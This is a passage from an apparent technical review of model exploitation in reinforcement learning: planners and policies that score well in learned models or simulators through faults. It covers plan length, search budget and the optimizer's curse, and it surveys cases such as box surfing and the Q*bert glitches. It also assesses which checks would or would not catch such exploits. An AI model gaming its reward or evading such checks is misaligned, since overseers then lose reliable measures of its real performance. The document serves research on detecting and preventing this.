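For longer horizons, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds some reversal in any set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. A geometric argument explains why. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state. From any policy, one direction of change in these probabilities raises the policy's value fastest in the learned model, and one raises it fastest in reality. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

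Unless one model gives every policy the same value, the two models can avoid this only if their values increase fastest in the same direction at every setting of the action probabilities where both have a nonzero gradient. In that case, they rank all policies identically. Because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement in one small region implies agreement everywhere.

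Restricting the planner to policies that almost always take the same action in the same state does not help, since their action probabilities can still change slightly. A finite list of policies rules out such small changes, but it does not protect against exploitation in general. Skalse and co-workers proved that for almost any finite list, there is an imperfect substitute for the true reward function that never ranks two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for transition models.

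### Plan length on four control tasks

*HaM-World* (2026) tested whether simulating more steps helps. Its learned model borrows from the physics of energy conservation to keep long predictions from drifting. The planner uses the cross-entropy method with six rounds of 128 candidate sequences, normally simulates six steps, and replans after every action. The test kept the trained models fixed, changed only the number of simulated steps, and measured the real return on four tasks: swinging up a pole, running, spinning an object with a finger and reaching a target with an arm.

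| Task | Return with 6 steps | Best return | Return with 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 with 12 steps | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 with 14 steps | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 with 6 steps | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 with 6 steps | 126.0 | −16.3% |

The best plan lengths were between 6 and 14 steps, and planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The paper attributes the losses to a trade-off between foresight and accuracy. The error in the predicted state did grow quickly, for example from 1.43 after five steps to 11.55 after twenty on Finger Spin. But the size of the error does not account for the size of the loss. Reacher Easy had the largest error after twenty steps, 14.05, and lost only 16 per cent of its return.

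This experiment does not quite test Jiang's bound, because shortening the plan does not make the planner more short-sighted in Jiang's sense. The planner's discount factor is 0.99 whatever the length of the plan, and it adds another network's estimate of all later rewards to the end of each simulated plan. Shortening the plan therefore replaces simulated rewards with that estimate.

The search also became harder as plans grew. The number of candidate sequences stayed the same, but a plan for the six-jointed cheetah grew from 36 numbers to 120. Some of the loss at 20 steps could be because the search found plans that scored worse even in the model.

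### Lower returns and false returns

A horizon test measures loss of performance, which can have causes other than exploitation. In the following invented example, a longer plan lowers the real return from 90 to 40 in two different ways.

| Planner | Predicted return | Real return | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 20 steps, exploiting the model | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| 20 steps, searching badly | 45 | 40 | 5 |

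The last two rows have the same real returns, so only the predicted returns show which planner exploits the model. *HaM-World* does not report predicted returns for different plan lengths, so its results are consistent with exploitation but do not establish it.

The paper does compare predictions with outcomes for six-step plans. In 600 situations, the researchers scored the same 64 action sequences with their model and with TD-MPC2, a competing planner, and then ran them in the simulator. The average error in predicted reward was 0.19 for their model and 0.61 for TD-MPC2. The sequence their model ranked highest was actually the best in 33 per cent of situations, compared with 15 per cent for TD-MPC2.

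These figures measure how well a model ranks plans, and the paper rightly notes that a planner needs correct rankings rather than correct scores. But an average absolute error does not show whether the model overrated the plan that the planner chose. If a model overrates all 64 sequences by the same large amount, the error is large but the choice is unaffected. If the planner were exploiting the model's errors, the model would overrate the chosen plan more than the others, and the overestimate would grow with the length of the plan. Boney and colleagues plotted predicted against actual rewards for optimised plans, and repeating those plots at several plan lengths would test for this.

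The same caution applies, less strongly, to the ten-state problems. Arumugam and colleagues report the loss in the true problem, not the return that the planner expected. Poor search is a less likely explanation, since value iteration can solve a ten-state model almost exactly if it runs long enough. Model error must therefore cause most of the extra loss at long horizons. But the model may have underestimated the return of the best policy, so that the planner chose a worse policy whose return it estimated correctly. The loss would then be just as large, even though the planner had not exploited an overestimate.

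### Short rollouts from real states

One way to limit accumulating errors is to simulate only a few steps at a time, starting each run from a state observed in the real environment. Michael Janner and co-workers did this in MBPO in 2019, and MOPO and DreamerV3 did so later.

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, a five-step rollout is error-free 95 per cent of the time, and a 100-step rollout only 37 per cent of the time. Short rollouts also leave less room to set up an exploit that takes several steps, unless the recordings already contain part of the setup.

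A policy trained on short rollouts from recorded states can still exploit a model error near one of those states. For example, if the model of a maze is missing a wall, a single recorded visit to the cell beside that wall is enough, because the policy can start there and step through.

Simulating fewer steps reduces the false scores that come from model errors, but more of the score then depends on the estimate of later rewards. The edge-of-reach problem can inflate that estimate even when the model is perfect.

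### Distant goals and a misleading score

Success in a navigation task can depend heavily on the score at the end of a short plan. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, which predicts latent states rather than images, on TwoRoom, a task in which a point has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to look 25 moves ahead and scores each plan by how close its final predicted latent state is to the latent state of a goal image. It carries out the whole plan before making another.

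Singh compared three trained models on goals that lay 25 or 100 moves ahead in the recordings. The one-step error in the table is relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts.

| Model | One-step error | 25 moves ahead, 50 allowed | 100 moves ahead, 50 allowed | 100 moves ahead, 150 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
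| Released LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For nearby goals, success rose with model accuracy. For distant goals, the least accurate model did best. With 50 moves allowed, it finished an average of 41 units from the goal, while the two more accurate models finished 117 and 123 units away, farther than the 111 units for random actions.

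These results come from one training run per model, and the models differed in more than accuracy: the least accurate one received one past frame as context, while the others received three. The distant goals were also unusual. The recorded episodes are at most 101 frames long, so a goal 100 frames ahead can only come from an episode that ran to the time limit. The policy that made the recordings had solved 1.5 per cent of those episodes.

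The planner looked 25 moves ahead in every column of the table, so the experiment varied the distance to the goal, not the length of the plan. The results therefore don't show whether a smaller one-step error allows a planner to look further ahead, though they seem to contradict that idea.

In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traced the failures to the planner's score. The corrected model made good predictions beyond the range that the planner used, with 9 per cent of the baseline's error after 25 moves and 19 per cent after 75. But the distance between latent states rose with real distance only up to about 80 units, then levelled off and fell slightly beyond 120. For a distant goal, a plan that moved the point further away could therefore get a better score.

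The follow-up also included a fourth model. Across all four, models whose latent distances better matched the order of real distances succeeded more often on distant goals. The rank correlations were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, and the corresponding success rates with 150 moves allowed were 80, 66, 26 and 14 per cent.

Singh then replaced the score and left the corrected model unchanged. Success on distant goals rose from 26 to 88 per cent when the planner minimised the distance between positions that a linear readout extracted from the latent states. It rose to 98 per cent, the same as for nearby goals, when the score came from a small network that estimated the number of steps between two states. The network had learned only from pairs of recorded images and the number of frames between them. For two points the same straight-line distance apart, its estimate was 24 per cent higher if they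 were in different rooms, while the original score, which the planner also minimised, was 4 per cent lower.

The original failure is a reward fault, because the score would still have favoured some plans that led away from the goal even if the model had predicted every latent state correctly. The length of the plan mattered only indirectly, because a planner that simulates 25 moves towards a goal 100 moves away has to rely on its score for the remaining distance.

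The repairs worked less well on the released LeWorldModel. Decoding positions raised success on distant goals from 14 to 70 per cent, but the step-counting network raised it only to 34 per cent. The network was first trained on real images, and its average error was 18 frames on the predicted states used by the planner, compared with 10 on real ones. Training it on both kinds of state reduced these errors to about 8 and 7 frames, and the 34 per cent was measured after this change.

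Singh attributes this to predicted states drifting too far from real ones for the network to judge them reliably. The search may also have favoured predicted states whose remaining distance the network underestimated, which would be model exploitation. Singh reports the network's average errors, but we would need its errors on the plans the planner chose to tell the two explanations apart.

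## How the amount of search affects exploitation

When a search scores many plans and keeps the highest scorer, that score is probably too high, even if the model underrates plans as often as it overrates them. The search favors plans the model overrates as well as plans that are good, and a larger search has more chances to find an overrated one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and analyzed it for people choosing between investments or projects. It applies equally to a planner that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 action sequences.

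### The best of many estimates

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimate of each option has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option will on average get 0.85 less than expected. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the same calculation works for any number of options. The highest of N independent estimates lies below a value v only if all N do. If each estimate lies below v with probability F(v), this happens with probability F(v)^N. For 1,000 estimates, this probability is one half when F(v) is 0.9993, which puts v at 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the winning plan's average error when all plans are equally good and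 have errors of size s.

| Plans compared | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |

The error grows slowly. Doubling it from 3.2s to 6.5s would take more than ten billion plans.

If each plan's estimate is unbiased, the winner's average error (its estimate minus its true value) is never negative. Call the chosen plan A and the truly best plan B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because A was chosen, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's error is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, because which plan is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so A's error averages zero or more.

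The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 0.54, and if they are −2, 0 and 2, it is 0.21. The 2006 paper gave incorrect figures of 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to an error in their simulation. The curse also weakens when all the options share some of the same error, because shared error does not affect which one is chosen.

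The curse by itself does not make a larger search harmful. Suppose the real values of the candidate plans and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning plan's predicted lead over the average candidate is then real. With ten candidates, the winner leads by 2.2 in the model and 1.1 in reality. With 1,000, it leads by 4.6 in the model and 2.3 in reality. The larger search roughly doubles both the transfer gap and the real return.

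Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value. In this example, that means halving every score. The prediction becomes correct on average, but the planner still picks the same plan because the scores stay in the same order. The correction changes the choice only if the model is more uncertain about some plans than others, which is the idea behind MOPO's penalty. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions, and nobody knows the distribution of a learned model's errors in unfamiliar states.

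### Depth and budget in a toy model

A toy example illustrates how the optimisation budget interacts with the length of the plan. The agent has four actions at each step, and all plans are equally good in reality. The learned model's reward prediction at each step has an independent random error of size s.

The errors partly cancel along a plan, so a plan of H steps is typically off by s√H, or 3.2s for ten steps. The best of 1,000 random plans is off by about 3.2 times as much, or 10s. A full search tries all 4^H plans. The average highest error among N plans cannot exceed σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the size of each plan's error. With σ = s√H and N = 4^H, this limit becomes

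s√H × √(2H ln 4) ≈ 1.67 × s × H.

| Steps | Typical plan | Best of 1,000 random plans | Limit for a full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2s | 10s | 17s |
| 20 | 4.5s | 14s | 33s |
| 100 | 10s | 32s | 167s |

In short trees, the best plan stays somewhat below the limit, and it gets proportionally closer as the tree deepens.

With a fixed number of candidates, the overestimate grows with the square root of the depth. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a formula that helps explain why. For several equally good random walks, the expected maximum is the sum of the expected increases in the maximum at each step. Once the totals have spread apart, a further step rarely changes the leader, so it adds little. In a full search, by contrast, every leading plan branches into four continuations at each step, and the search keeps the luckiest.

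Depth and budget therefore limit each other's effect on the overestimate. A planner that looks one step ahead has only four plans to compare, and it overrates the plan it scores highest by about 1.03s however long it searches. At ten steps, going from 1,000 plans to all 1,048,576 raises the overestimate from 10s to at most 17s. Looking further ahead increases the overestimate more when the search is more thorough.

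### Errors that a search can steer towards

Real model errors are correlated across steps. They cluster in unfamiliar states, so a plan that stays in such a state can collect the same error repeatedly. If the model overrates one state by s per step, a plan that spends ten steps there is overrated by 10s, as much as the best of 1,000 random plans in the toy model.

Unlike evenly spread errors, rare, large errors can also make a bigger search pick plans that perform worse in reality. Suppose a model predicts most plans perfectly, and their real values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 500 passes through a fault in the model, so the model scores it 10 when its real value is −5. The table shows the results when a search draws plans at random and keeps the one the model scores highest.

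| Plans tried | Chance of finding the fault | Average score in the model | Average real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 6% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 18% | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 9.1 | −3.9 |

At first, more search finds better legitimate plans. Further search becomes likely to find an error in the model, and the real score then falls while the score in the model keeps rising.

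The search budget matters much more for finding rare faults than for benefiting from ordinary luck. If an exploit needs one exact sequence of ten moves with four choices each, 1,000 random plans have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and a million have a chance of about 61 per cent. Most optimisers also search more efficiently than random sampling. The cross-entropy method, for example, samples more candidates similar to an exploit that works a little.

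Some planners search over *macro-actions*, each a short list of numbers that stands for a chunk of ordinary actions. The model trains only on macro-actions that a network derives from recorded behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the cross-entropy method, free to choose any numbers, exploited macro-actions outside this set, which could have a good predicted outcome but poor intermediate steps. Its remedy keeps the search close to macro-actions that real behaviour could have produced. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and limits each number in the search to between its 2nd and 98th percentiles in that set. Both methods restrict which macro-actions the planner considers without changing the amount of search.

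### Larger policies on Lunar Lander

Arumugam and colleagues enlarged the set of policies available to an optimiser and recorded scores in both the learned model and the real environment. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land gently in a target area. The agent observes eight quantities, such as position, speed and tilt, and at each step fires one of three thrusters or none. The researchers recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps from a policy as it learned, and trained a network to predict what follows each action. They then trained new policies in this model with a policy-gradient method and tested them in the original game.

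The policies had a single hidden layer of 1 to 2,000 units, and the results are averages over 40 runs. Larger policies scored higher in the model throughout this range, but in the original game the score rose only up to about 250 units and then fell.

With the usual bias terms, a policy with 250 hidden units has about 3,250 parameters and one with 2,000 has about 26,000. The larger network can represent every policy that the smaller one can, so the better landing policy was still available to it. Training instead produced a policy that scored higher in the model.

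The experiment varied the size of the policy, not the number of training steps. The two are related, since a larger network may improve more in the same number of steps with the same training settings. But the result is direct evidence only about the effect of a larger set of candidate policies.

### Training on many simulators

Another way to shrink the overestimate is to score each policy in more simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots whose masses, friction and delays are uncertain. They draw n versions of the simulator with different values for these constants and train a policy on its average score across them. Their *simulation optimisation bias* compares the best score on the drawn versions, averaged over many draws, with the best score that any single policy could achieve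 over all possible versions:

bias = average of (best score on n drawn simulators) − (best score over all simulators).

The bias is never negative, because the policy that is best overall is a candidate for every draw, so the policy that wins on a draw must score at least as well on it. On average, the bias also never grows as n increases. A set of n + 1 simulators contains n + 1 subsets of size n, each leaving out one simulator. The best single policy for the full set cannot score higher on it than the average score of policies optimized separately for each subset.

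In an invented example, a constant c is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a controller that chooses a number θ scores −(θ − c)². The best fixed θ is 0, which scores −1. An optimiser with one simulator sets θ to that simulator's c and scores 0 there, but it averages −2 over both cases. With ten simulators, each with its own random c, it scores −0.9 on average in those simulators and −1.1 over both cases. With n simulators, its average score in them exceeds the best achievable average by 1/n (the bias) and its own average over both cases by 2/n (the transfer gap).

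Muratore and colleagues tested this kind of training on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved the simulated tasks but failed in all but two of the real trials on the plate and in all of those on the cart. Policies trained on many versions of the simulator mostly worked on the real machines without further training. The study varied the simulators but not the length of the search, so it is evidence for the remedy rather than for the effect of search budget.

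The theory assumes that the real robot resembles another simulator drawn from the same family. Sampling more simulators does not protect against a fault they all share, such as the rule that made box surfing possible.

Muratore and colleagues also use the bias to decide when to stop training. They draw new simulators, train new policies on them starting from the current policy, and measure how much each new policy outperforms the current one on those simulators. If the margin is too large, they start again with more simulators.

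### More search at play time

DeepMind's MuZero plans in a learned model and can search for longer during play than it did in training. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested how much the extra search helped in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero searches by running simulations that build a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows promising moves to the edge of the tree, adds one position there and uses that position's estimated value to update the average values of the moves that led to it.

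MuZero trained on Go with 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second. When given up to ten seconds per move, it kept improving and matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches with the exact rules. Errors in the learned model therefore did not outweigh the benefit of a hundredfold increase in search.

On Atari, MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score over 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model. The test recorded only real scores, so it cannot show whether the search was exploiting errors in the model or had stopped finding better moves. The second explanation is plausible because MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following its policy network.

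Some features of MuZero's search probably make exploitation harder. The policy network directs most simulations towards moves to which it assigns high probability, and a move's value is an average over many simulations, so one absurd prediction has little effect. MuZero also keeps correcting its model with data from the real games it plays, much as DreamerV3 keeps correcting its own model with real experience.

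More computation can help even when real observations do not correct the planner's predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner received only the first observation and then planned from its own predictions for up to 100 steps, so its errors could build up over the whole episode. It succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36 per cent with thirty-step rollouts, which took six times the computation. Replanning from real observations raised the thirty-step figure to 52 per cent. The test increased rollout depth and computation together, so it does not separate their effects.

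### Gradient steps counted one by one

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, varied the amount of search while keeping the model fixed and recorded both predicted and real results. Their task, AntMaze, puts a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A gradient-based planner, H-JEPA, starts with random candidate plans and changes their actions to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal. At each of 720 points in the task, they ran the plans produced after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps from the same simulator state and measured the actual remaining distance. All distances are squared distances in the model's latent space.

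| Gradient steps | Real distance to the subgoal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The first ten steps achieved almost all of the real improvement. The predicted distance to the subgoal kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and real distances grew from 8.6 to 16.7. After 90 steps, the predicted final distance was about 6.7, while the real one was 23.4.

Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting the gradient of a plan's predicted score into the gradient of its real result and the gradient of the model's error in the plan's favour. Near a plan that is already about as good as the search can find, the first part becomes small, so further steps mostly increase the error.

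They also tested how well the same model ranks plans from different sources. At each of 300 states, they carried out eight plans from each source. Random guessing would identify the best of the eight 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picks the best plan | Real distance after the pick | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 90 steps | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
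| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Network that proposes plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model helped compare ordinary plans but not the results of a long search. The correlation of −0.03 may exaggerate this difference, because eight winners of the same search could be of similar real quality and therefore hard for any model to rank. Similar quality would not affect the average overrating, which was about nine times as high for the gradient search as for recorded actions.

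Choosing the best of 100 proposals from the network, without any gradient steps, reduced the real distance to 20.2, lower than the gradient search reached with any number of steps. Trying more random starting candidates helped much less. The original planner solved 68, 80 and 68 per cent of 50 maze tasks in three runs, an average of 72 per cent. With five times as many starting candidates at the lowest level, it averaged 70 per cent over three more runs. In failed runs, the planner set 2.3 per cent of its subgoals inside walls, where the robot can never be, compared with 0.9 per cent in successful runs.

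Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the number of planning updates at a single decision in PushT, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. Chen replayed the same first ten commands, gave the next planning step 4, 8 or 12 updates, and then returned to 8 for the rest of the episode. The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, 8 with 8 updates and 7 with 12. In the two cases where the outcome changed, the plan with more updates had a better predicted score, but the episode failed.

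This is weak evidence, because both changes come from one of the eight starting scenes, tested with two related models. Chen lists several possible causes besides errors in the predicted dynamics, including a misleading distance measure and later decisions. More updates did not turn any failed case in this small set into a success.

In many settings, extra search may not improve performance. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports that the search budget needed to match full planning varies a lot between models and tasks. Its method tests smaller budgets on development episodes and accepts one if performance stays within a set tolerance. This greatly reduced the computation used for planning, while success rates stayed competitive.

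### Budget in the earlier cases

Only two of the earlier cases varied the amount of optimisation with everything else fixed. Tian and colleagues ran a longer search on the Wall task, and Kidambi and colleagues continued training without MOReL's cut-off. In both, more optimisation against a fixed learned model reduced real performance, though not for every robot that Kidambi and colleagues tested. The Lunar Lander and AntMaze results agree, and they also show a growing gap between predicted and real results.

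The comparison of Adam with the cross-entropy method on Half-cheetah is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in how they search as well as how strongly.

A longer search probably made the exploits found by Sims's evolved creatures and the hide-and-seek agents more likely, because trying more variants gives more chances to complete a chain of setup steps. This is an inference, since the published anecdotes about Sims's creatures don't compare larger and smaller populations, and the opponents in hide-and-seek changed as training went on. The closest thing to a measurement of this effect is the comparison of one-hour and five-hour scores on Q*bert, where agents reached the blinking platforms only with the longer training, in one run of three.

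## What a check on single actions would catch

A larger search is more likely to find an exploit, so the people who run it need a way to notice one. The simplest safeguard is to check each action by itself and reject any outside normal use, meaning any that someone who had never heard of the exploit would still have a reason to refuse. This works only if the exploit contains such an action. The table shows whether each of the main cases does.

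| Case | Fault | Form of exploit | One action outside normal use? | Did early actions pay? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brake | Stored force rolled over to zero | Extreme action | Yes, its size | No setup needed | Near-perfect scores at once |
| Five-in-a-row | Rivals' boards outgrew their memory | Extreme action | Yes, its distance | No setup needed | Rivals crashed |
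| Carbon atoms | Energy formula failed at distance zero | Extreme design, no actions | Yes, all atoms at one point | No setup needed | Impossible result |
| Twitching swimmers | Time steps added energy | Many small errors | Depends on the threshold | Yes, a little per swing | Probably by watching |
| Jumpers | Collision response too strong | Setup steps | No | No | Probably by watching |
| Soft robots | Simulator noticed floor contact late | Many small errors | No, the fault needed a small body | Yes, some drift per bounce | Vibrating robots |
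| Wall-climbing robots | Bug in the game engine | Unclear | No | Unclear | Robots on the walls |
| Q*bert, blinking platforms | Bug in the game | Setup steps | No | Yes, ordinary points | Score near a million |
| Q*bert, luring the enemy | Game did not count a lost life | Setup steps | No | No, the agent waited | Agent stopped finishing levels |
| Mario's stomp from below | Game checked only the direction of motion | Setup steps | No | Unclear | Probably by watching |
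| Box surfing | Movement force needed no footing | Setup steps | No | No, −1 per step | Probably by watching |
| Doom fireballs | Model underrated fireballs | Setup steps | No | A point per step for any survivor | Probably by watching |
| Chemical reactor | Model wrong about abrupt changes | Errors along a long plan | Perhaps, the speed of change | Not reported | Pressure passed the limit |
| Wall task | Model underrated movement | Many small errors | Perhaps, the size | No, only the end counted | Plans missed the goal |
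| Half-cheetah with Adam | Errors in the learned model | Probably many small errors | Not reported | Yes, predicted speed | Simulator became unstable |

In eight of the fifteen cases, no single action was anomalous. Three cases contained an obviously extreme value, three depend on the threshold for calling an action anomalous, and the published account of the last does not describe the actions. "Probably" marks an inference, because the accounts seldom explain how anyone noticed the exploit.

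Most entries in the last column are easy to notice, such as a crash, a ridiculous score or a robot walking up a wall. An exploit that raised the score a little and looked normal would be missing from the table. Researchers often don't publish even the exploits they notice. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers usually fix the bug, change the experiment and pass the story on by word of mouth. Sixteen of the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected had not been published before.

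### Limits on the size and speed of actions

Caps on braking force and on the distance of a move would have removed those two exploits. The reactor needs a rate limit, which bounds how much a command can change from one step to the next. The limit could be set to the largest change that the conventional controllers made in the recordings. This would have excluded the abrupt valve movements, but the optimiser would still have had a plan of 900 numbers to adjust, and it might have found a false reward in slower movements.

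It can be hard to choose a threshold for twitching. In the spring example with drag, a limb begins to gain free energy at a little over one swing per second. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also forbid ordinary paddling. A looser limit of two swings per second would stop the fastest twitching but still allow 1.6 swings per second, a rate that, without drag, multiplies the limb's energy by 2.7 every second.

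Exploits are even harder to detect from single actions in the games. In Doom, blocking any of the player's three moves would make the game unplayable, and box surfing uses the same grab and movement force as ordinary play.

A check that sees the state as well as the action could catch more. A rule that no agent may grab the object it is standing on would have stopped box surfing, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The same bias can make a safeguard seem more obvious than it was before the exploit appeared.

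### Four kinds of check

Other checks examine the actions' consequences, how familiar the behaviour is, or whether it works elsewhere. The last two columns of the table below are inferred from the mechanics of each case, since the original experiments included hardly any of these checks.

| Check | What it needs | Would probably flag | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | A sensible range and rate for each command | Brake, five-in-a-row, perhaps the reactor | Surfing, Q*bert, Doom |
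| Physical consistency over a window | Positions, speeds and forces, and a law that they should obey | Twitching, jumpers, soft robots, surfing | Q*bert, Doom |
| Distance from recordings | Records of normal behaviour and a threshold | Reactor | Errors in familiar states |
| Replay elsewhere | A second simulator without the same fault, or the real system | Most simulator exploits | Q*bert, whose bug is also on the console |

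### Physical consistency over a window

A creature's energy should change only by the work its joints do minus the energy lost to drag, all of which the simulator can calculate. At 1.6 swings per second, the twitching limb gains a surplus of 1 per cent per step. A check that allowed up to 2 per cent per step would pass it every time, even though the surplus compounds to 170 per cent over 100 steps.

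Surfing breaks a different law. The rider and box together can gain horizontal momentum only from the floor, and friction with the floor slows them down. A momentum check could therefore flag the first step of the ride, even though the actions that caused it were ordinary. The check's author would have to assume that the agent can't propel itself without pushing on the floor, and count the movement force as a push from the floor only while the agent touches it.

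*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuGuard, a related check for robot benchmarks. SimuGuard records the state at every physics step (4 milliseconds in one benchmark). It flags an object that has just touched something, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second and changes velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one step. It then confirms that the object actually travels, and discards motion that a fall would explain or that the robot caused indirectly through another body.

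In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can overlapped a basket wall by about two centimetres, though the two were not touching, and had immediately pushed them apart. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a fixed threshold in the collision code. With a smaller threshold, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. The jump in speed happens within one physics step, so no camera frame captures it, and the recording shows only a can in flight.

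This fault mostly hurt the policy. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, it occurred in 40 of the policy's 44 failures. It also occurred in 19 of its successes, and an ejected can sometimes landed back in the basket. Reinforcement learning in the same simulator might reinforce such lucky ejections, which is why *Physical AI* lists numerical artifacts as a hazard.

SimuGuard's rules would probably flag something like Sims's jumpers, which gained speed from a contact although nothing had pushed them. They would probably dismiss box surfing, because the box moves at the same speed as the agent holding it, so the agent appears to be moving the box.

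Such checks are harder with learned models, which may not represent energy or force at all. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a network that predicts a four-legged robot's joint angles and joint speeds separately, so one can test whether the predicted angles change as the predicted speeds require. This test ranked some groups of learned simulators well by accuracy but did not work as an alarm while a simulator was running. The learned copy of Doom has no comparable test, because no conservation law determines when a monster fires.

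### Distance from recorded behaviour

The familiarity penalty for planners and the uncertainty penalties for policies trained on recordings are checks of this type. In a doctoral thesis, Wilkins (2023) applied the idea to video-game testing by treating a bug as something abnormal compared with an agent's earlier experience.

Choosing the threshold is again difficult. Singh's simulator used disagreement within an ensemble to measure uncertainty. This disagreement ranked the prediction errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but it was a poor measure of their size. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68 per cent expected from a well-calibrated estimate. An operator could use it to decide which runs to inspect first, but not to conclude that a run is within a given distance of the truth.

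Unfamiliar behaviour can also be good. The recordings available to Singh contain ten episodes of one trotting gait, with no falls, so any other gait would look suspicious. In hide-and-seek, a comparison with earlier games would have flagged surfing when it first appeared, but also the first use of a ramp.

### Replay in another simulator or in reality

Running the behaviour in a second environment can expose a fault without any theory of what the fault might be, provided the second environment does not share it. Zhou and colleagues put the same can at 300 resting positions inside its basket, without a robot. The PhysX engine, with the benchmark's settings, threw the can out from 91 per cent of them. The MuJoCo engine did so from 5 per cent with its default settings and from 42 per cent with stiffer contact. Disagreement between engines is a useful warning, though it does not show which engine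 is right. *Physical AI* points out that a soft contact model can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam, and a second simulator with soft contacts would reproduce the false success.

SimuGuard can isolate the cause by rebuilding an episode bit for bit and replaying exactly the same actions with one physics engine setting changed. On the can task, 21 of the policy's 23 failures contained an ejection, and 18 of the 23 became successes when the replay limited how fast the engine pushes overlapping objects apart. But when the policy made fresh attempts at another basket task with this limit on, its success rate fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent.

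Testing the policy itself is also more informative than testing the simulator's predictions. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the robot model, and all of them predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Singh then trained policies in these copies and ran them in a separate physics model, where the policies from 13 of the copies failed. The physics model was hand-built and Singh used no real robot, so even this test compares one simulation with another.

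### Measured detection rates

Few studies measure how often an automatic check finds an exploit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. The detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the hacked episodes (recall), and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct (precision). The six kinds include exploits of faulty rewards, so these rates are not specific to simulator exploits.

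Research on video-game glitches is closer to the cases here, because a glitch is a fault in a simulated world, though usually nobody was trying to exploit it. On *VideoGameQA-Bench*, a public test, the general-purpose model GPT-4o identified glitches in single images with 82.9 per cent accuracy. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the same model, given the same instructions, reached only 46 per cent on images from a game-development setting. With a written description of the bug, a system could pick out a frame that showed it in 89 per cent of videos, but this helps only after somebody has noticed the bug.

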